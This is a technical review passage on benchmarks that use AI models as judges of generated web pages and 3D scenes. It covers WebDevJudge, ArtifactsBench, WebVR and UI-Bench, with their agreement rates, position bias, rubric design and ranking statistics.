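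WebDevJudge started with 10,501 votes on pairs of web pages. Removing repeated requests left 6,730. Gemini 2.5 Pro then screened the requests for safety and scored them for clarity and for how much interaction they implied, which left 2,460. Another 747 pairs were removed because a page failed to load or came up blank. WebDevJudge sampled 700 of the remaining 1,713 pairs and discarded 46 during labelling, leaving 654.

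The interaction filter kept only requests that scored at least 8 out of 10. In the examples given to Gemini, a chess game scores 9, a site selling craft chocolate scores 5, and a request for a unique and beautiful design scores 3. About a third of the final pairs still fall under digital design, but the filter removed most requests that are only about looks, which makes the benchmark harder for judges that cannot operate the page.

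### How far people agree

Two of the researchers first relabelled 100 pairs by trying out the running pages. They then repeated the exercise on 50 pairs with a rubric for each request:

| Comparison | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Expert and original vote, no rubric | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Experts, human-written rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Experts, model-written rubric | 90.0% | 95.1% |

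Without a rubric, the experts agreed about as often as the MT-Bench voters, who reached 63% with ties counted. In most of their disagreements, one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. They gave the same verdict on 65 pairs. If the second column covers the pairs on which both named a winner, there were at most 65/0.913 ≈ 71 such pairs, and the experts chose opposite pages on at most about 6. That leaves at least 29 of their 35 disagreements in which only one expert called a tie. More of the disagreements with the original votes may have been over which page was better, up to about 15 of 47.

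Each rubric has about 30 yes-or-no tests. Writing one by hand took around 20 minutes, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for the full set. Under written guidelines, the annotators also had to put working functions before looks unless the request was about design, choose between two well-built pages by looks, and name a winner if they saw any important difference. They used the rubric to decide hard pairs. On a sample of the final labels, the two annotators agreed 89.7% of the time.

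Much of this improvement concerns ties, and with ties left out, agreement rose only from 91.3% to about 95%. Higher agreement also doesn't bring the labels closer to what users want. A visitor may prefer a handsome page with a dead button, but a vote for that page would usually count as an error under the guidelines. WebDevJudge's labels therefore record how two software engineers apply a standard that puts function first, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a small group may share biases.

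Other benchmarks have had similar trouble with human ratings. In a pilot for *Cookie-Bench* (2026), which also tests generated web pages, human raters found it easier to say which page was better than to give absolute scores for function or appearance. In *Vision2Web* (2026), which tests models on building websites from visual designs, the annotators' preferences had a rank correlation of 0.78 with each other. Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, and professional designers also differ about appearance.

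### Agreement by judge and format

Of the 654 labels, 269 favour the first page, 276 favour the second and 109 are ties. A judge that always named the second page would therefore agree with 42% of them. Li and colleagues tested 17 models, using the prompt with scored criteria described earlier. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Single-answer grading | Pairwise | Pairwise, pairs with a winner | Ties recognised, of 109 (calculated) |
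|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% | 83.5% | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.2% | 70.2% | 82.2% | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9% | 69.0% | 80.7% | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 67.7% | 80.4% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% | 76.7% | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.0% | 54.7% | 58.5% | 39 |

GPT-4.1 was the best judge in pairwise comparison, with 70.34% agreement, while humans comparing the same pairs reached 84.56%. Claude 4 Sonnet matched only one label fewer than GPT-4.1, so the order of the two isn't meaningful. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics behind the labels but gained no visible advantage from this.

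The last column is derived from the two before it. GPT-4.1 matched 460 labels, including 455 of the 545 that name a winner, so it matched only 5 ties. A judge that never matched a tie could not score above 83.3%, even if it picked every winner correctly. Humans matched 553 labels, so they matched at least 8 ties and possibly far more. Some of the 14-point gap between GPT-4.1 and people therefore comes from differences in when they call a tie, but the published totals are not enough to calculate how much.

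The scoring rule probably contributed to the missed ties. The 13 criteria give each page a total between 13 and 65, and the code records a tie only if the totals differ by at most one point. Three of the criteria also concern code quality, such as readable variable names, which a person trying out the page never sees. But the criteria made little difference overall. Asked only to name a winner or a tie, GPT-4.1 scored 68.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet 70.0%.

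*WebCraftBench* (2026), which scores generated applications with automated tests, reached higher agreement with human votes, matching them on 168 of 197 pairs (85.3%). But it seems to count only votes that picked a winner, so the most comparable WebDevJudge figure is GPT-4.1's 83.5%, and the two benchmarks used different pairs. WebCraftBench's errors were concentrated among pairs it scored closely. Agreement exceeded 90% when the scores differed by more than a modest amount, which suggests having people judge the close pairs.

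Pairwise comparison beat single-answer grading. Li and colleagues report an average gain of more than 8 points, and averaging the differences for all 17 models gives about 10. The gain ranged from 5 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Li and colleagues argue that scoring from 1 to 5 requires a steady internal standard of quality, which the models lack, whereas comparison requires only noticing differences.

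Two further results support this. Any two models usually agreed on more than 75% of pairs under pairwise comparison, but typically on 50% to 65% under single-answer grading. Single-answer grading also improved when judges marked the yes-or-no rubric instead of scoring each criterion from 1 to 5. On pairs with a winner, GPT-4.1 rose from 69.7% to 74.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 53.4% to 73.4%. The rubric did not consistently help in pairwise comparison, where GPT-4.1 fell from 83.5% to 81.3%.

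The judges agreed with each other more often than with the human labels, so they must share many of their errors. A majority vote among them would not correct those errors.

### Position bias

To measure position bias, Li and colleagues showed three judges every pair twice, with the pages swapped the second time. The judges either named a winner directly or scored the criteria. In the remaining cases, the judge's verdict changed with the order, and the table shows which position it leaned towards:

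| Judge | Prompt | Same verdict | Leaned to first | Leaned to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Direct | 89.6% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| | Criteria | 87.9% | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 83.3% | 0.9% | 15.8% |
| | Criteria | 85.2% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 84.1% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| | Criteria | 83.5% | 7.3% | 9.2% |

The prompt with criteria includes an instruction to avoid position bias, while the published direct prompt does not mention the bias. Consistency was nearly the same with both prompts, so the instruction seems to have had little effect. The direction of a model's bias can also change with the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the first page with one prompt and slightly favoured the second with the other.

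None of this is visible in the overall scores, where swapping the pages changed agreement with the labels by no more than about 1.5 points. The winners are divided almost evenly between the two positions, so a judge that favours one position gains about as many matches as it loses. If a leaderboard always showed the new system second and used GPT-4.1 as the judge, the new system would win some comparisons because of its position alone.

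Li and colleagues tested whether judges fall back on position only when the pages are equally good. They found that, among the pairs with inconsistent verdicts, ties made up no larger a share of the human labels than wins or losses. They conclude that the preference for a position is built into the models and does not merely break ties.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Only one pair in six is a tie, so even if the judges wavered twice as often on ties as on other pairs, the pairs they wavered on would still include fewer ties than wins for either side. The annotators were also told to name a winner wherever they could, so many close pairs are labeled as wins. The result shows that judges waver on pairs where humans saw a difference, though the difference may often have been small.

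The MT-Bench remedy, which records a tie unless the same page wins in both orders, lowered agreement with human preferences on WebDevJudge in five of six tests. With criteria, GPT-4.1's agreement fell from 70.3% to 68.3% and DeepSeek-V3's from 67.1% to 64.4%. When the verdict changes with the order, recording a tie is right only if humans also called a tie. This happens about 17% of the time if ties are no more common among these pairs than overall. Keeping the verdict from one order would be right for about half of the pairs that humans did not call a tie, or roughly 40% of all pairs whose verdict changes. The remedy still prevents page order from unfairly favoring one system, so a benchmark may reasonably accept slightly lower agreement.

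Newer models can have a much stronger position bias when they see only pictures. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on WiserUI-Bench, which has 300 pairs of interface designs whose winners come from experiments with real users. GPT-5 picked the winning design 89.8% of the time when that design came second, but only 33.9% of the time when it came first. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 84.6% and 28.1%. Both models chose the second image in about 78% of comparisons. GPT-5 picked the winner in both orders for only 31.1% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 for only 26.4%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

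### Code and screenshots

To find out what evidence the judges relied on, Li and colleagues took away either the code or the screenshot. These are the pairwise results for five models that can process images:

| Judge | Code and screenshot | Code only | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.1% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 63.5% | 59.5% |
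| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 60.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.6% | 62.4% | 57.2% |

The scores with both the code and the screenshot are lower here than in the main results, so only differences within this table are informative. Removing the code lowered scores by 6.4 points on average, and removing the screenshot lowered them by 1.2. In single-answer grading, all five models scored 0.5 to 3.4 points higher without the screenshot than with both.

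The difference is unsurprising because the screenshot shows the page as it first loads, while the code also covers the other tabs, the forms, what each button is supposed to do and most of the styling. The benchmark further favours code because it selects requests that involve a lot of interaction, and its labels put function before looks. Screenshots might well matter more for pages made to be looked at.

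Models given only a single screenshot still agreed with the annotators 57% to 59% of the time, about 15 points above the score for always choosing the second page. Apparently, either a page's appearance when it loads is a good indicator of how well it works, or it influenced the annotators more than it should have under the guidelines.

In a later study, Bougie and colleagues gave judges WebDevJudge screenshots without code, and all of them had low agreement with human preferences. The strongest existing models were only a few points apart. The researchers' own specially trained judge did best, but its improvement was modest. They suggest that some preferences depend on how the page behaves in use, which a screenshot cannot show.

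### A renamed feature

Judges that read code can also take a requirement too literally. One rubric required a row with a text label and a set of stars for rating the category "Demonstration". The page had such a row, but its label was "Presentation". The judge's instructions were to accept equivalent features, such as a heading with different wording. The human annotator marked the requirement as met, but a language model that read the code and an agent that operated the page marked it as unmet.

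The human verdict depends on what the user asked for. If the user had named "Demonstration" as a category, the wrong label would be a fault. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics from the requests, and when a request was general, it sometimes added specific details that the request didn't contain. In a related case, the request asked only for categories, but the rubric required particular ones such as "Organization". GPT-4.1 and the human annotators accepted the page's own categories, while DeepSeek-R1 and the clicking agent UI-TARS-1.5 did not. So at least in this example, some 2025 judges could recognise that different categories met the same request.

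In single-answer grading with the rubric, the static tests carry half the total weight, and each request has about 16 of them. Each wrongly failed test therefore lowers a page's score by about 3 percentage points, and a page with five renamed rows could lose 15. A rival page that used the rubric's wording would lose nothing, so the judge would prefer it for a reason unrelated to quality. Li and colleagues describe this error as frequent and give examples, but they don't report a rate.

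### Testing one feature at a time

Li and colleagues built WebDevJudge-Unit to test whether a judge can tell a working feature from a broken one. It has 502 test cases from 105 of the requests. Each case consists of a page, an action and an expected result, such as clicking a "Market" tab and seeing a list of cryptocurrencies. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cases, and people tried each action in the running page and found that 279 worked and 223 did not.

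Two judges read the code, and UI-TARS-1.5 operated the page. The published precision and recall give the number of errors of each kind:

| Judge | Evidence | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Broken features passed | Working features failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.1% | 97 of 223 (43%) | 28 of 279 (10%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Code | 69.6% | 93.5% | 73.7% | 114 of 223 (51%) | 18 of 279 (6%) |
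| UI-TARS-1.5 | Clicking | 82.4% | 70.3% | 75.1% | 42 of 223 (19%) | 83 of 279 (30%) |

GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS-1.5 were each right in 377 cases but erred in opposite directions. The most common fault, in 36% of the broken cases, was an element that was present but did nothing, such as a question-editing text field that would not accept changes. In another 31% the element was missing, which should be easier to detect from the code.

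In one of its errors, the clicking agent overlooked the "regenerate" button it had to use, although the button was visible in the screenshot, and reported that the task was impossible.

Some of the test cases are also flawed. In one, the judge must scroll through a chat to older messages, but the expected result is that the user is logged out. About 8% of the cases labelled as broken have unreasonable, ambiguous or overly detailed requirements. A judge can get these cases right without finding any fault in the page.

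### Why the clicking pipeline lost

Li and colleagues' interactive judge, a pipeline of planner, executor and summariser, agreed with only 60.6% of the labels, even though the pages were chosen for their interactivity, which should have given it an advantage.

Comparing that with GPT-4.1's 70.3% is unfair to the pipeline, which graded each page separately. Of the 17 models that did single-answer grading from 1 to 5, only GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than the pipeline. The closest comparison is with eight models that marked the same rubric, also one page at a time, but read the page's code instead of clicking through the page. On pairs with a winner, they scored between 73.2% and 75.1%, slightly above the pipeline's 70.8%.

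Li and colleagues blame errors that accumulate from stage to stage. The plan could be faulty before the agent started, and the agent then added its own mistakes. In practice the plan was the rubric itself, so a test that was too vague could not separate two pages, and one that was too specific failed a page for a harmless variation, as in the "Demonstration" case.

The error rates from WebDevJudge-Unit show how quickly such mistakes can hide a real difference. Suppose each page has ten interactive features, of which nine work on page A and seven on page B. UI-TARS-1.5 passes 70% of working features and 19% of broken ones, so it would on average pass

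$$9 \times 0.70 + 1 \times 0.19 \approx 6.5 \quad \text{on A}, \qquad 7 \times 0.70 + 3 \times 0.19 \approx 5.5 \quad \text{on B}.$$

A true difference of two features shrinks to one, and chance moves the difference by about two features either way. If the errors were independent, A would come out ahead only about 60% of the time.

GPT-4.1's error rates give nearly the same result for interactive features, so the pipeline's deficit probably comes from elsewhere, and the static tests are a likely source. In those tests, the agent had at most six steps to find an average of about 16 visible elements, while the code contains all of them. The pipeline agreed with 51.1% of the labels using only the static tests and 55.7% using only the dynamic ones. Using only the few tests for the page's general intention, it agreed with 39.5%, which is worse than always naming the second page.

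WebDevJudge also combined the language-model judge with the agent. The model marked the intention and static tests, and a dynamic feature passed if either judge passed it. Agreement rose from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3. These gains, about eight pairs each, could be chance. The rule can credit working features that the agent failed to operate, but it also passes every broken feature that either judge passes. It therefore loses the agent's main strength, which is catching features that look right in the code but do nothing.

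Clicking agents have since improved. In Vision2Web, people checked an agent's verdicts on 250 test steps from generated websites and found 218 (87.2%) correct. UI-TARS-1.5 had been right in 75.1% of cases, though on a different test. Because the share of steps that really worked is not given, it is unclear whether the Vision2Web agent still fails working features more often than it passes broken ones. In Arena's 2026 study, judging from interaction as well as code raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human preferences from 65.6% to 69.1%, so the 2025 result reflects a weak agent and pipeline more than a limit of interactive judging.

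## ArtifactsBench and WebVR: rubrics for judging rendered output

Rubrics made the human labels in WebDevJudge much more consistent. Several benchmarks now give rubrics to visual judges too, along with screenshots or video of the page in use. A fixed script clicks and scrolls through the page, so the judge sees some of its behaviour without operating it.

### How ArtifactsBench grades a page

*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, has 1,825 requests for games, web applications, simulations, vector graphics and other things that run in a browser. One request is for a chess game that lets people play each other online and save their progress.

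Each request has its own checklist of ten items, each worth up to 10 points. Hunyuan-Turbos, a Tencent model, drafted the checklists and people revised them. The first four items are specific to the request. For the chess game, one item gives 0 points if the core game logic is missing, 5 for basic movement and 10 for the full rules, including castling. The other six items change little between requests and cover robustness, innovative features, redundant features, code structure, visual design and smooth interaction.

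The benchmark's code extracts the page from the model's answer and opens it in a browser. It takes one screenshot before, one during and one after a scripted interaction. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the request, the model's full answer, the checklist and the screenshots, and gives a total out of 100. A model's benchmark score is its average total over all requests.

Three screenshots can show that a menu opened, but not that a game still works after twenty moves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Some checklist items also require things that no screenshot can show. The chess checklist, for example, requires a response within 100 milliseconds of a click and transitions that last 300 to 500 milliseconds. The judge can look for these times in the code, but it can't measure them.

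### What the two agreement figures measure

ArtifactsBench reports 94.4% agreement between its leaderboard and WebDev Arena's, and up to 90.95% agreement between its verdicts and those of human experts on pairs of outputs.

The project page, Tencent Hunyuan's *ArtifactsBench*, describes the 94.4% as a normalised footrule score. The footrule adds up how many places each model moves between the two rankings. The usual normalisation divides this by the largest possible total and subtracts the result from 1:

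$$1-\frac{\sum_i |r_i-s_i|}{\lfloor n^2/2\rfloor}$$

Here $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the two ranks of model $i$, and $n$ is the number of models. With 12 models, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours gives a total of 4 out of a possible 72, for a score of 94.4%. Two unrelated rankings would score about 33% on average, not 0. The two leaderboards also use different requests, so the score doesn't show whether the judge and a person would agree about any particular page.

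The 90.95% is the share of output pairs that the judge put in the same order as front-end engineers' median scores did. Several engineers independently scored the outputs of six models on 280 requests, without seeing the judge's scores. Six outputs make 15 pairs per request, or 4,200 in all. Because these include every pairing of the six models, many of the comparisons were probably easy.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the engineers rose from 87.10% with one screenshot to 90.95% with several. Its agreement was lower in a separate test that gave it only one kind of input, at 79.06% from the code alone and 74.94% from the screenshots alone. Screenshots did not help Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the benchmark's second judge, which scored 72.41% with none, 68.08% with one and 71.34% with several.

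Neither agreement figure shows that the scores out of 100 are right. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the stable release as judge, the models' ranking stayed the same, but GPT-4o's score fell from 38.0 to 33.5. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave much higher scores than the Gemini preview did, rating Claude 4 Sonnet at 78.9 rather than 55.8.

The two judges also ranked the top models differently. The Gemini preview scored itself above Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1-0528, while Qwen scored it below all three. Zhang and colleagues call such differences minor, but readers of a leaderboard care most about the top places. The scores alone can't show whether Gemini favoured itself or whether Qwen, the weaker judge, was wrong.

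### Why a ranking can be right when verdicts are weak

A judge can get many pairs wrong and still rank two models correctly, provided its errors are random. Suppose people would prefer model A's page to model B's in 60% of pairs, and the judge is right 65% of the time whichever page is better. The judge chooses A when A is better and it is right, or when B is better and it is wrong:

$$0.60 \times 0.65 + 0.40 \times 0.35 = 0.53.$$

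The errors reduce A's lead over an even split from 10 points to 3. With enough pairs, chance is unlikely to reverse that lead. The standard error of the judged win rate is about 1.6 points with 1,000 pairs and 5 points with 100, so A comes first about 97% of the time with 1,000 pairs and about 73% with 100.

Now suppose that the judge also dislikes A's style, which makes it 5 points less likely to choose A in every pair. A's judged win rate falls to 48%, and B takes the lead. These are the chances that A comes first:

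| Number of pairs | Random errors only | Random errors and a 5-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Adding more pairs reduces the random error but not the bias, so it only makes the wrong order more certain. The bias would be hard to detect from the judge's overall accuracy, which falls only from 65% to 64%, because the judge is right less often when A is better (60% instead of 65%) but more often when B is better (70%).

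In general, if A truly wins a share $p$ of pairs, the judge is right with probability $a$, and the bias against A is $b$, then A's judged win rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (p-\tfrac{1}{2})(2a-1) - b.$$

If a judge is right 90% of the time and model A truly wins 60% of pairs, it takes a bias of 8 points to cancel A's lead. If A truly wins only 52%, a bias of 1.6 points is enough. Close agreement between two leaderboards is therefore weak evidence that the judge can correctly rank models that are nearly equal, or a new model whose style it is biased against.

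Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found both patterns in real data. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of chat answers from nine systems, and each pair had a vote from a Chatbot Arena user. The table's last column is calculated from Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

| Judge | Kappa with human votes | System pairs in the human order, of 36 |
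|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 |

Two judges reproduced nearly the whole human ranking even though their kappa was 0.30 or less. The kappas are low partly because the study excluded pairs that users had called ties but allowed the judges to call ties. The judges did so in 12% to 22% of cases, and each tie counted as a disagreement.

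Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts it took to reliably identify the system voters preferred, using the 23 pairs in which voters preferred one system at least 60% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of these pairs, while eight of them required 50 or more human votes. But with up to 100 verdicts, Opus 5.5 could not reliably identify the preferred system in eight pairs, and GPT-6 Luna could not in 16. Han and Kim conclude that bias, not noise, limits how much extra verdicts help. For instance, all five judges rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did.

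Even a crude grader can rank models well when they differ enough in quality. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that a program that only searched answers for the expected words ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, although it agreed with people much less on single answers.

### WebVR's test with and without rubrics

*WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a rubric improves a visual judge. In this benchmark, a model receives a screen recording of a website and must build a page that looks and behaves the same. Each of the 175 tasks has a rubric of 32 to 248 yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion covers one visible property, such as whether the menu icon is in the top-right corner, and a page's score is the share of criteria it meets.

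For the test, five interface experts compared generated pages on 50 tasks and chose the one closer to the recording. Three judges scored the same pages from their code, from a video of them in use, or from both. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts' consensus:

| Evidence | Rubric | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi-K2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | No | 56% | 62% | 60% | 59.3% |
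| Video | No | 62% | 66% | 72% | 66.7% |
| Both | No | 58% | 58% | 76% | 64.0% |
| Code | Yes | 76% | 76% | 78% | 76.7% |
| Video | Yes | 68% | 84% | 86% | 79.3% |
| Both | Yes | 78% | 86% | 96% | 86.7% |

The rubric raised agreement in all nine comparisons, by 6 to 28 points. Without it, two of the three judges did worse with code and video than with video alone, but all three did best with code and video together when they had the rubric, perhaps because the criteria specified what to look for in the code.

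WebVR's 96% is the best of these results, but it comes from 48 matches out of 50, so the true rate could be as low as about 86%. The judge that achieved it, Kimi-K2.5, is the benchmark's official judge and also leads its leaderboard, with 79.1 points to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 78.5. When Dai and colleagues ran the judge three times on a subset of the tasks, the overall score had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so a lead of 0.6 points is not convincing even if Kimi-K2.5 does not favor its own output.

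Without the rubric, judges gave higher scores, bunched good and bad models into a narrow range, and ranked the models differently. Bunching may explain some of the lower agreement, because a judge that gives two pages nearly equal scores has little basis for ranking them. Dai and colleagues call the scores inflated only in comparison with the rubric scores, since the experts chose between pages and did not score them.

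The size of the improvement may also be specific to this task. The experts compared each page with the original recording, but the judges are listed as receiving only the generated page's code and video. If the judges without a rubric never saw the original, they had to guess what the page was meant to look like. Much of the rubric's benefit would then come from describing the target, and a rubric would help less when the judge already has the user's full request.

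### A judge that is too strict

In *Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a user records a web page while pointing at parts of it and saying things like "move this below that". The tested model must either edit the page or write out the user's instructions in full. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decides for each step whether the model identified the right element and change. It reads the edited page's code and looks at pictures only to check replaced images, so it is mostly a static judge.

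One human evaluator made the same decisions for 1,451 steps before seeing the judge's answers. The last column shows how far the judge's average score was above or below the human's:

| What the judge checked | Agreement | Kappa | Judge minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited page: right element | 75.7% | 0.50 | −1.0 points |
| Edited page: requested change made | 76.5% | 0.46 | −10.7 points |
| Edited page: earlier change revised | 68.9% | 0.34 | 0.0 points |
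| Written instructions: right element | 81.6% | 0.63 | −10.2 points |
| Written instructions: right action | 80.1% | 0.61 | −8.6 points |

The judge was about 10 points too strict on three of the five checks. On revisions, its errors cancelled out, so its average score matched the human's exactly, even though the two agreed least there. With only one human evaluator, we can't tell how much of the disagreement would also occur between two people.

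This strictness does not necessarily change the ranking. When Han and colleagues replaced the judge with DeepSeek-v4-pro on a set of 300 recordings and six models, the order stayed the same. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, two adjacent models swapped places. However, the six models' scores ranged from 16 to 51 under the original judge, so most of the order was easy to reproduce.

A kappa in this range is not unusual for a judge with a rubric. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), which tests models that work across several media, reports a Scott's pi (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.41 for its Gemini judge.

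### Close pairs in BlenderWorld

*BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents build 3D scenes in the modelling program Blender. A judge marks about 12 yes-or-no criteria per task, using rendered views of the scene and the project file for properties such as exact dimensions. It also rates eight general qualities, such as realism and proportion, from 1 to 10. The overall score weights the criteria and the ratings equally.

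Three people compared each of 150 pairs of scenes, and 147 pairs had a majority verdict. Fang and colleagues counted a pair as close if the average of three judges' scores differed by less than 10 points out of 100. The figures for all pairs and for close pairs are enough to work out the rest:

| Judge | All 147 pairs | 70 close pairs | Other 77 pairs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 83.0% | 68.6% | 96.1% |
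| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77.6% | 58.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76.9% | 55.7% | 96.1% |

The three judges were almost equally good on the clearly different pairs, so the best judge's advantage came almost entirely from close pairs. A validation set with few close pairs would have made all three look excellent. People could also call a tie, which a judge can match only by giving both scenes exactly the same score. If people called more ties on close pairs, that would explain part of the drop.

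Closeness here depends only on the judges' scores, so, as with WebCraftBench, people could judge just the close pairs.

The criteria alone agreed with people less often than the general ratings did. With GPT-5.6-terra, agreement was 73.5% for the criteria, 79.6% for the ratings and 83.0% for the two combined. The gap was much wider with Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 56.5% for the criteria and 76.2% for the ratings. This seems to contradict WebVR, but the rubrics differ. BlenderWorld uses only a dozen criteria, so two good scenes can easily tie, and a tie cannot match a human preference for one of them. WebVR's rubrics have at least 32 criteria and often far more, so ties are less likely. BlenderWorld's ratings also have a written description for each level, which makes them more structured than the single free score that WebVR tested.

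### Who writes the rubric and what it omits

Language models wrote the first drafts of all the rubrics in ArtifactsBench, WebVR and BlenderWorld. In WebVR, five models wrote criteria from a text description of each fictional website. Each model also built a version of the page, and the recording shows the highest-scoring one. Dai and colleagues then deleted every criterion that this version had failed.

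This keeps a model from losing points for something the recording doesn't show, but it depends on the judge marking the original page correctly. If the judge wrongly passed that page on a criterion, a perfect copy could later fail that criterion. The rubric also can't cover details that appeared in the finished page but not in the description, so a model can miss them without losing points.

Five of the ten items in ArtifactsBench concern the code more than the appearance. Zhang and colleagues note that o3-mini ranks slightly higher on their benchmark than among human voters because its code is robust and easy to extend. They count this as a strength of the benchmark, and a developer maintaining the code might agree, but a visitor who only uses the page would not notice. The sample chess checklist also deducts 3 points for each redundant feature, such as a music player, and adds 3 for each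 surprise feature, such as exporting games with commentary, which a user who asked for a chess game may not want either.

BlenderWorld's rubrics had the most thorough review. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and edited the criteria, and at least two models independently checked each rubric, with some human review. A reviewer who objected to a criterion had to give a counterexample, either a valid scene that would fail or a faulty one that would pass. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the 13 agents tested, and Fang and colleagues used its scenes to find ambiguous criteria, so the rubrics may fit its work better than other agents' work. Even these criteria missed much of what makes a scene look good. On art and animation tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.6 out of 100 on the criteria but only 64 on the general ratings.

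*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when rubrics were clarified without human labels, judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. It also cites work on essay scoring and instruction following in which examples and a separate call for each criterion tended to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it. WebVR's judge marks up to 248 criteria in a single call.

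A rubric may also leave unclear whether doing nothing counts as success. In Omni2Web, Nemotron 3 Nano made almost none of the requested edits. Its score for revising earlier changes was 9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and 75% with GPT-5.5. The gap is probably because the finished page already looks right when a user asks to undo a change that the model never made. This component accounted for most of the difference between the model's overall scores, 16.4 with Gemini and 30.7 with GPT-5.5.

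## UI-Bench and design ratings: judging visual appeal

A page can meet every listed requirement and still look bad. To measure appearance, a benchmark must use either people's preferences between pages or a model's predictions of those preferences.

### Expert votes in UI-Bench

In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) had people judge the visual appeal of sites made by ten commercial tools that build a website or app from a written description, including Lovable, Replit and Figma Make. GPT-5 wrote 30 client briefs, six for each of five kinds of site, such as online shops and portfolios. Every tool built a site for every brief in August 2025, for a total of 300 sites. The tools ran on their default settings, and the researchers kept the first version that displayed properly.

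The voters were 194 people with professional experience in interface design or related work. They could name more than one role, and 65% were designers, 57% web developers and 60% researchers. In each vote, an expert saw two sites made for the same brief and answered the question "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" Jung and colleagues thought that asking which site people liked more would measure personal taste instead of professional standards. The voting software hid the tools' names, randomized which site appeared on the left, required a full-screen view of each page before the vote, and did not allow ties.

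The experts cast 4,075 votes, about 21 each. TrueSkill, a rating system first designed for video-game players, turned the votes into a ranking. Every tool starts with a rating of 25 on each brief. A win raises the rating and a loss lowers it, and an unexpected result changes it more. A tool's final score is its average rating over the 30 briefs. These are the top three and bottom three:

| Rank | Tool | Rating | 95% interval | Votes won |
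|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchids | 30.1 | 26.6 to 33.6 | 67.5% |
| 2 | Figma Make | 27.5 | 24.1 to 30.8 | 57.1% |
| 3 | Lovable | 27.1 | 23.8 to 30.5 | 54.8% |
| 8 | Base44 | 23.5 | 20.2 to 26.8 | 47.4% |
| 9 | v0 | 22.2 | 18.9 to 25.6 | 41.2% |
| 10 | Replit | 21.0 | 17.6 to 24.3 | 38.9% |

Orchids' published interval overlaps with those of the next seven tools, and even Figma Make's overlaps slightly with Replit's. But the intervals look too wide for this many votes. Each tool was in about 815 comparisons, so its win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain Orchids' 10-point lead. The intervals may describe a tool's rating on a single brief instead of its average over 30. The middle of the ranking is unclear either way, because five tools won between 46% and 51% of their votes.

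The study included no sites by human designers, so a high rank does not mean a tool's work is good enough for a client. Figma Make accepts only short prompts, so it received condensed briefs.

Jung and colleagues chose human votes because common automatic measures of image quality sometimes contradict human preferences, especially for designed images. One predictor trained on web pages reached a correlation of about 0.85 with human ratings, but Jung and colleagues note that a good correlation on one dataset doesn't guarantee that a predictor will choose correctly between two pages or work well on other sites. These objections apply mainly to older image metrics, so how well a multimodal model would judge visual appeal remains an open question.

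### How far designers agree

A client question may reduce the role of taste, but it can't remove it. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) measured how much designers disagree by having 20 of them judge the same 600 pairs of mobile screens, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated from 100 descriptions. For each pair, the designers chose one screen as better or much better and couldn't call a tie.

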